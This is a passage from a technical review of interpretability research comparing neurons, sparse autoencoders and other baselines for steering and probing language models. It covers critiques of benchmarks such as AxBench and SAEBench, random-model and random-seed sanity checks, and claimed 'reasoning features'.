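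Using the hidden activations instead of the MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller and removed much of the neurons' disadvantage against autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by ranking the units with RelP instead of the usual method, which averages gradients at several points between two inputs. RelP needs only one pass because it replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it computes the gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. They also used RelP with the autoencoders, but it helped them less.

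The original comparison therefore put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways, and correcting both produced a tie. This weakens the case for autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train and add reconstruction errors that neurons do not have. Arora and colleagues call for every new method of this kind to be compared with neurons. The evidence for the tie is fairly narrow. It comes from one grammatical task with four sentence templates, though they report supporting results in two Gemma models.

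Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The neurons fell into groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like those Anthropic researchers had found among learned units in another model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. But Arora and colleagues had picked 23 neurons by hand from 257, guided by written descriptions, which makes the resemblance less surprising. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

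Two further studies in November 2026 questioned the case against neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

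In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also predicted from a short description, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and it is much easier to tell a neuron's concept from random text than from closely related concepts.

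The Qwen result may not mean that larger models are easier to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), forum user inneratom-ai reports testing 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed at each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

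Neurons have also had mixed results against trained methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text and to steer the model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Probes trained on labelled examples therefore remain the baseline that neurons or latents need to outperform when detecting a known concept.

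## Answering a baseline comparison: the case made for sparse autoencoders

After sparse autoencoders lost comparisons in AxBench and the 113-dataset probing study, their supporters replied that the critics had used the method badly, that the benchmarks measured the wrong thing, and that the method is meant for a different job. Whether the critics misused the method is the easiest of these to test, since supporters can rerun the benchmark using it as they think best.

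### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argued that AxBench used poorly chosen latents for steering. People usually describe a latent by the texts that activate it, but a latent that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept.

Arad and colleagues gave each latent two scores, one for each role. Both scores start from the logit lens, which converts the latent's direction into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, using the same matrix the model uses to produce its output. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

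For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the latent. They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. This needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per latent.

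Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent for "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Weak steering with it does nothing, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school". Another latent, for "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength makes the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess. In the two Gemma models tested, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

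Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on the larger model, keeping only latents above a chosen output score. They took the scores of the other methods from AxBench:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
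| Autoencoder, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, but part of it appeared before they applied the filter. The unfiltered rerun accounts for about 29% of the gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. They suggest they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model judging the responses is unstable.

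Another possible cause, found in their appendix, is the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test responses and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose two responses have ratings of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) for concept, relevance and fluency. Under AxBench's rule, both responses score 0, and so does their average. Averaging first gives ratings of (1, 1, 2) and a score of 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises scores most when responses fail in different ways. The autoencoder scores in the last two rows are therefore not on the same scale as the rest of the table.

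The filter causes a second mismatch because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so dropping the latent also drops the concept. The filtered score is averaged over only the remaining concepts, whereas the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 are averaged over all 500. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents in a random sample from every layer.

They also make a small mistake in reporting the result. They say that the filtered latents reached 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20, but that is the ratio to LoRA, which they do not count as a representation-based method. The correct figure, the ratio to ReFT-r1, is 86.7%.

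The comparison within their own rerun is sounder because it uses one scoring rule throughout. The filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, so the output score helps predict which latents will steer well. This is useful to someone who can choose among concepts, but someone who needs a particular concept may learn only that its latent is unsuitable.

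Others have since proposed different selection rules. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* ranks latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's prediction of the next token, and reports steering 52.52% better than with the output score. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with many latents at once. They replaced half of the 100 top-ranked latents with random picks from slightly further down the ranking, and some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. Their rule adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. In five of six combinations of model and task, the best autoencoder method beat both difference in means and a probe's direction. But this compares the best of eight autoencoder variants with only two other methods, and the main comparison does not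 include prompting or finetuning.

### Labelling latents with Stack Exchange tags

AxBench's subtitle is *Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) gave the most direct answer in May 2026, in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They attribute much of the sparse autoencoders' poor scores to the automatic descriptions from which AxBench took its concepts. Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, had already named these descriptions as a partial cause.

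Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these descriptions with tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and treated the latent as predicting a tag if this share exceeded a threshold. They then scored each match between a latent and a tag by

F = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

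TP is the number of posts with the tag that the latent flags, FP is the number of posts without the tag that it flags, and FN is the number of posts with the tag that it misses. The weight c depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their settings make c about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as a miss, and a latent that is often active on other subjects will score badly. They required at least 50 posts per tag, removed latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

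They steered Gemma-2-9b-it at layers 17 and 32, fixing the latent's value at one of 20 strengths. They tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, without using layer 17 or the other four forums. For each pair, they generated responses to 20 instructions, chose the strength using 15 of them and tested it on the other five. They repeated this with different splits.

Jørgensen and Hansen say they depart from AxBench by choosing a separate strength for each latent, and that AxBench used one strength for all. This is a mistake, because Wu and colleagues state in AxBench that they chose the strength separately for every concept. The real difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen had three times as many responses to base the choice on.

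For several forums, the average score was about level with AxBench's LoRA score (roughly 0.6 on this model), though prompting still did better. As a control, steering with 100 random latents and their original descriptions gave about the same low scores as in AxBench. This suggests that the improvement comes from the selected latents and tags, not from a more generous test.

### Whether the comparison is like for like

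AxBench fixed its list of concepts before testing how well each method could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead chose concepts that some latent matched well. A tag that no latent matches is left out of the test, so it cannot lower the autoencoder's score. The minimum of 50 posts per tag also favours popular subjects, which, as they note, an autoencoder is more likely to have learned.

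Their own results suggest that the new concepts are easier. Prompting, which does not use latents, also scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old descriptions. They think the model may understand the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have gained too, but they took its score from AxBench, which tested other concepts at other layers. When they call the two methods "on par", they are comparing LoRA on a harder list of concepts with autoencoders on an easier list chosen to suit autoencoders.

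The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags. On the concept rating alone, the gap between the two mostly closed. This is Jørgensen and Hansen's best result, and it shows that these latents make the model bring up the labelled subject. But they can also harm the rest of the response. When the researchers asked a model steered with a "China" latent about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. With an "alcohol" latent, it correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then added a warning to drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

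Better labels explain only part of the gain. Some of it comes from picking latents that steer well, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions. The output score contributed only modestly to that improvement from selection.

The title claims more than the paper shows. The results probably exceed AxBench's scores for difference in means, a simple baseline, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test difference in means on their tags. Prompting is the only baseline they ran on the same concepts, and it did better. They are more careful in the text, where they call the work a "partial rebuttal" and report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach.

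A fairer test would start with a list of concepts written by someone who had not seen the latents. Researchers would choose the best latent for each concept by its effect on the output, and run prompting, finetuning and difference in means on the same list. A concept without a suitable latent would count as a failure for the sparse autoencoder. Neither reply includes such a test. AxBench came closer when it used labelled texts to search for a latent for each fixed concept, but it chose the latents by how well they detected the concept. The search did not improve the results.

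### Faults in the benchmarks

Some complaints are about the tests themselves. Jørgensen and Hansen give four examples in which the judge rated a response 0 for the concept although the topic seems to be present. In one, a "Spain" latent made the model write in Spanish. But in three of the four, the response also got 0 for relevance or fluency, so correcting the concept rating would have left the overall score at 0. They also ran a small trial with students. The students rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but their ratings gave no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method over another.

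Benchmarks that rank autoencoders provide stronger evidence of bad measurement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of these benchmarks. Two of its measures, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did particularly badly. SCR starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man. Researchers then switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. TPP checks whether switching off the latents that matter most to one probe leaves related probes unaffected.

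SCR and TPP scores both fell during training when researchers switched off 500 latents, which would mean an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Chanin also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so their true quality could be measured. With many latents switched off, SCR gave higher scores to worse autoencoders. TPP was also very noisy. With 50 latents switched off, one autoencoder's TPP score averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to mean much.

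Anyone who had improved an autoencoder by following these scores may have been following noise. But the audit does not help rebut the probing results. The most reliable measure Chanin tested was adapted from Kantamneni and colleagues, with their 113 datasets. For a typical score of 0.800, a difference of 0.008 between single runs was enough to tell two autoencoders apart. Even this measure had trouble separating small variations of one design. The audit is also about ranking autoencoders, so it does not show whether Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison with ordinary probes was fair.

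### Discovering concepts nobody has specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept the negative results for known concepts but argue for using sparse autoencoders for discovery, which Google DeepMind's team had also called promising. For example, a researcher might not know in advance which features of a headline attract readers, even though the answer may be a familiar idea such as "surprise". An autoencoder helps by supplying a list of candidate concepts that is long enough to be useful and short enough to search.

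The best evidence in the case for sparse autoencoders is a study by Movva and others on generating hypotheses from text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts such as headlines, picked the latents that best predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and had a language model describe those latents. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

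In a second case, Anthropic researchers used a close relative of the autoencoder to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. The model seemed to be planning its rhyme, and further interventions supported this. A researcher could hardly have chosen "rabbit" to probe for without already suspecting the answer.

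Peng and colleagues also point out that a latent can miss half of the headlines that express surprise, which makes it a poor detector, and still suggest that surprise matters. Researchers can then label the headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. This check catches false suggestions, but it does not reveal concepts that the autoencoder never learned, so failing to find a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

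The evidence is less favourable to sparse autoencoders when the baseline is a language model doing the same task. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated hypotheses about how models' responses differ. They counted a hypothesis as valid if a judge found the trait it described at least one percentage point more often in the target model's responses. Hypotheses from autoencoders were valid more often than those from language models when they compared several models at once, but the rates were similar in their other three comparisons. They suggest that their language-model baselines lost information by summarising or clustering the responses, so a better-designed baseline might do as well as autoencoders. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) concludes that simple language-model baselines are competitive at this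 kind of task, finding how one model's behaviour differs from another's.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains many of the results, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may consider known concepts the more important problem. The negative results still apply for a company that wants its model to stop doing something specific.

### Whose criticism counted

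Jørgensen and Hansen's title prompted Aryaman Arora, one of AxBench's lead authors, to ask on Twitter whether anyone had ever written a diss track of a paper. Christopher Potts, another of its authors, answered in June 2026 with a rap produced with the music generator Suno. One verse mocks sparse autoencoders and the other mocks causal methods, including Potts's own DAS. The long annotations added later are more serious.

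Potts doubts that autoencoders allow free discovery. The researcher fixes the number of latents in advance, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most general or most common concepts in a model. Researchers also adjust the training until the results look sensible, which is an indirect form of supervision. Potts estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope, the set of autoencoders used in AxBench, would cost over $200,000, and argues that many small supervised models would be cheaper. The cost matters less to people who can download finished autoencoders, but these are available only for models that someone else has chosen.

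Potts also objects to how the field changed its mind. In August 2024, Potts had warned publicly that researchers were converging on autoencoders without a record of empirical success. By Potts's account, most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders began to voice doubts. Potts argues that opinion then swung abruptly and too far, with evidence about one kind of tool treated as if it discredited the whole practice.

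The timing also fits a simpler explanation. Opinion may have shifted because several negative results arrived close together, with AxBench in January 2025, the probing study in February and Google DeepMind's post in March. Smith and colleagues gave parallel work as one of their reasons, and Peng and colleagues describe their decision as a response to AxBench and the probing study. If this explanation is right, outside criticism did influence opinion, though partly through insiders.

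Insiders are also worth listening to because people who report against their own interest are less likely to have neglected the method they were testing. Several members of the DeepMind team had helped to build Gemma Scope, and the probing researchers wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Potts, by contrast, had a competing approach and a benchmark to defend. But that is a reason to check an outsider's experiment carefully, which anyone could do because AxBench's code and data were public.

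The annotations also address whether a young field should have benchmarks at all. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, March 2024) argued that early sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells, a qualitative result, took many decades to lead to tools such as counting white blood cells in cancer research. Fixed measures may push researchers to refine existing ideas when they should be looking for new ones, and Potts accepts this danger.

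Potts worries that a field without benchmarks follows fashion. Well-known groups get attention whatever they produce, while an unknown researcher with an odd idea has no agreed way to show it works. Potts admits to some sour grapes, since Anthropic's ideas get noticed without a benchmark and an academic group's usually do not. Potts, who began in linguistics, also points out that a field can stay exploratory for a very long time. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a research programme in 1995, and linguists still joke that it has never become a theory.

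Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. Finding that a model represents "rabbit" before it writes the line is like observing a cell, and it needs careful checks more than a leaderboard. The claim that latents are a good way to steer a model is about a tool, so researchers can only support it by testing the alternatives too. Potts notes that AxBench took a few months and very little money, and that a company like Anthropic could afford to make a new version every week. But making benchmarks quickly is risky. SCR and TPP became part of the field's standard benchmark even though their scores can fall as an autoencoder learns, so researchers should test a new benchmark before using it to rank methods.

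## Testing a method on random models and random features

One way to test a benchmark, or the method it ranks, is to apply it where there is nothing learned to find.

### What a random control can show

Suppose a method scores 0.8 on a trained network. Researchers then replace the network's weights with random numbers and run the method again. If it still scores 0.8, the score is no evidence that the method found something the trained network had learned. In terms of odds,

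odds after the score = odds before × P(score if the method found learned structure) / P(score if it did not)

When the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change. Sutter and colleagues used random language models in much the same way to argue against unrestricted maps in causal abstraction.

A method fails this test if it scores about as well on the random network as on the trained one. The score is then not good evidence that the method finds real structure, but the method may still find real structure in the trained network and something different in the random one. A method passes if its score is clearly lower on the random network. This shows that it responds to some effect of training, but not necessarily the one that matters. For example, training changes the size of the weights, so a method that measured only their size would pass.

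*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made the test well known. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's layers, some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps.

Others then found faults in the test. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), answering a shorter paper by the same group, objected that it had ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction and had included pixels whose score was zero by construction. Once they corrected both, their own method's maps for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of task alone could make the maps look alike. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily pass the test, and that randomising only the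 upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' influence in place, so even a good map may not change much.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model. The versions differ partly in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

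| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own starting values, before any training | Starting values |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

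The control is the only version in which a word has no consistent representation, so its autoencoder should find nothing that anyone could describe.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. For each latent, a language model wrote a description based on texts on which the latent was active. The model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the AUC of these judgements.

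On the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control was near chance. Several other common measures, such as reconstruction quality, were also broadly similar. The random versions scored lower on the smallest models, and the gap narrowed with size. The gap on small models fits a 2023 result from Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

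The description score also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. On the one-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues reduced the number of latents from 64 times the dimension of the activations to twice the dimension, and the number of active latents from 32 to 4. These smaller autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their description scores were similar.

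One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z has only a few non-zero entries and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is still a sum of a few directions. The directions have changed, but an autoencoder can still look for them. In small experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser than before. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in random transformers.

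Other interpretability researchers replied online that the results were valid but partly due to the automatic descriptions. Many latents respond to a single token, and these are the easiest to describe, because "active on the word *tasks*" describes such a latent almost completely. A random network that starts from consistent embeddings can yield many of these latents.

The paper's own evidence supports this reply. Among the sampled latents from random networks were ones for "tasks", "small" and "Christian", while one from the trained network responded to phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

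H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the first token, p₂ is the share on the second, and so on. A latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. In random models it stayed low, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

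The average score therefore hides a difference that appears when researchers examine latents individually. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well contain more for autoencoders to find. An early version of their paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The version that appeared at ICLR in 2026 has a title about the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better.

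### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent writes. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
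- In the frozen encoder, a fixed random projection determines when each latent is active, but the decoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, both parts learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a latent, given a description of that latent. The probes use only one or a few latents. For causal editing, researchers replace the values of some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". This should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

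These are the results for one autoencoder design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

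No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on everything. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing.

The word "match" is also too strong for the wider results. Across two designs, two models and three layers, trained autoencoders did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap was not significant in the other 19 of 60, nearly a third, though Korznikov and colleagues write that it was roughly a quarter. With only three training runs per autoencoder, a non-significant gap does not show that two methods perform equally well.

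### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction w of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6s

where s is any direction at right angles to r, and training chooses s. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. A soft-frozen latent can reach about 0.6 with whatever direction training prefers.

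Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 latents. That rules out an exact match by luck, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to detect a concept or edit it. Their editing results are consistent with this. When they raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681. It was 0.562 when the directions were frozen at uniformly random values. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for editing. One-latent probing showed no such trend, scoring 0.659, 0.639, 0.637 and 0.669 across the same four conditions.

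Chanin ran controls as part of the SAEBench audit that help explain the difference. Chanin made two damaged copies of a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept the number of active latents about the same. The table gives scores for four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
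|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, small set of datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, adapted from Kantamneni and colleagues | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change the first three scores because those benchmarks use only the encoder. The frozen-decoder autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues has a fully trained encoder, so its probing score is weak evidence of what an autoencoder can do without learning. The frozen encoder is the better control for probing, and it scored 0.638 against 0.721.

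Even so, guessing gives 0.5, so a random encoder provides about 62% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. Chanin likewise warns that readers could mistake a random autoencoder's score of 0.744 for a weak but meaningful result. Among thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by accident, so papers should report a random encoder's score alongside any probing score.

Some ties are uninformative for another reason. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.512 at editing, and the frozen ones scored between 0.491 and 0.509. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The tie therefore suggests that the trained autoencoder could barely do the task at that layer, not that the frozen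 ones did it well.

### The revised claim about recovering features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features. In their February 2026 abstract, they reported that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. They concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms".

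The later abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes a narrower claim. It limits the poor recovery, now 7–9%, to three of the four designs tested. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in one synthetic setting. The paper now concludes that current metrics are "insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features" and offers its baselines as a protocol for future tests. A second version of the preprint appeared in November 2026, but the preprint's listing still carries the older abstract with its broader claim.

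The TopK result shows that training for sparse reconstruction can recover nearly every feature, at least under simple conditions. Korznikov and colleagues regard it as an artefact of the synthetic setting, since frozen versions of TopK stay competitive with the trained one on real activations. That inference is weak because it relies on the same metrics that they consider insufficient evidence of learning. The trained TopK autoencoder might have found real features without scoring much higher. The true features of Gemma-2-2B are unknown, so the experiment cannot settle the question.

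Random baselines also miss some faults in a metric. In Chanin's audit, the randomised autoencoder scored about zero on SCR and the trained one scored 0.208, so SCR passes the random test. But Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for artificial activations, using each feature's true direction and activity, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Researchers should therefore check both that a metric gives a low score to a method that has learned nothing and that it gives a high score to one that is right by construction.

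### Changing only the seed

A milder test repeats training and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If the latents are the units in which a model represents text, two runs should find mostly the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

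Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agree less from run to run. This is evidence against a sympathetic explanation of the disagreement, which is that a model has many more features than an autoencoder has latents, and each run finds a random sample of them. If the model has N features and each run finds m, two runs should share a fraction m/N of their features on average, so larger autoencoders should agree more.

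Their experiment with nine seeds is also hard to fit to this explanation. If every latent had a 42% chance of turning up in each of the other eight runs, the share missing from all eight would be

0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. The observed share was about 35%. Some latents evidently recur in run after run, while others appear once and hardly ever again.

The features that appear in only one run are not all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

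The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of the standard type, had found more than 90% of latents shared. TopK, which recovered almost everything in the synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues, was therefore among the less stable designs on real models.

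Agreement between runs also does not prove that a method is correct, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would produce perfect agreement. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models, using the autoencoders in Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind's team that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed, so part of the match probably came from the shared seed.

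The random seed can also change which of two similar methods looks better. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design with three seeds each. On several SAEBench measures, including one-latent probing on the smaller set of datasets, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Latents that seem to represent reasoning

A claim about particular latents needs a control designed to test it. Several papers have identified "reasoning features" by finding latents that are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that detects those words would show the same difference.

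*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such latents. It models an activation on reasoning text as a cue of size a along one direction, plus a part that varies with the phrasing of the reasoning and has overall size b, spread over many other directions. With a sparsity penalty λ and one latent per direction, the best value for each latent is the activation's coordinate along that direction, moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if the coordinate is within λ/2 of zero.

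Suppose a = 1, b = 1, λ = 0.6 and the variable part covers 100 directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.3, so nearly all become zero. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies less than 0.3% of the variable part's squared length survives on average, compared with 49% of the cue's. They acknowledge that this model is simplified, and a real autoencoder could devote extra latents to common ways of phrasing an argument.

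In their first experiment, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active. That range includes small effects, which were easier to find by chance because they classified each latent by its strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens. When only large effects are counted, the range in their main results is 23–66%, which is still enough to show that a difference in activity is poor evidence of reasoning.

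The second experiment covered 248 latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent detected, then looked for counterexamples to the idea that it detected reasoning. The model wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the latent and reworded real reasoning so that the latent would not activate. A non-reasoning text counted if the latent exceeded 50% of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples, and a reworded text counted if the latent stayed below 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds. Many latents responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

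This is good evidence that none of these latents tracks reasoning reliably. It is weaker evidence about reasoning in particular, because the main experiments have no positive control. Latents often miss many examples of the concept they are named after, so a latent for French or cooking might also fail a ten-round search. Running the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning.

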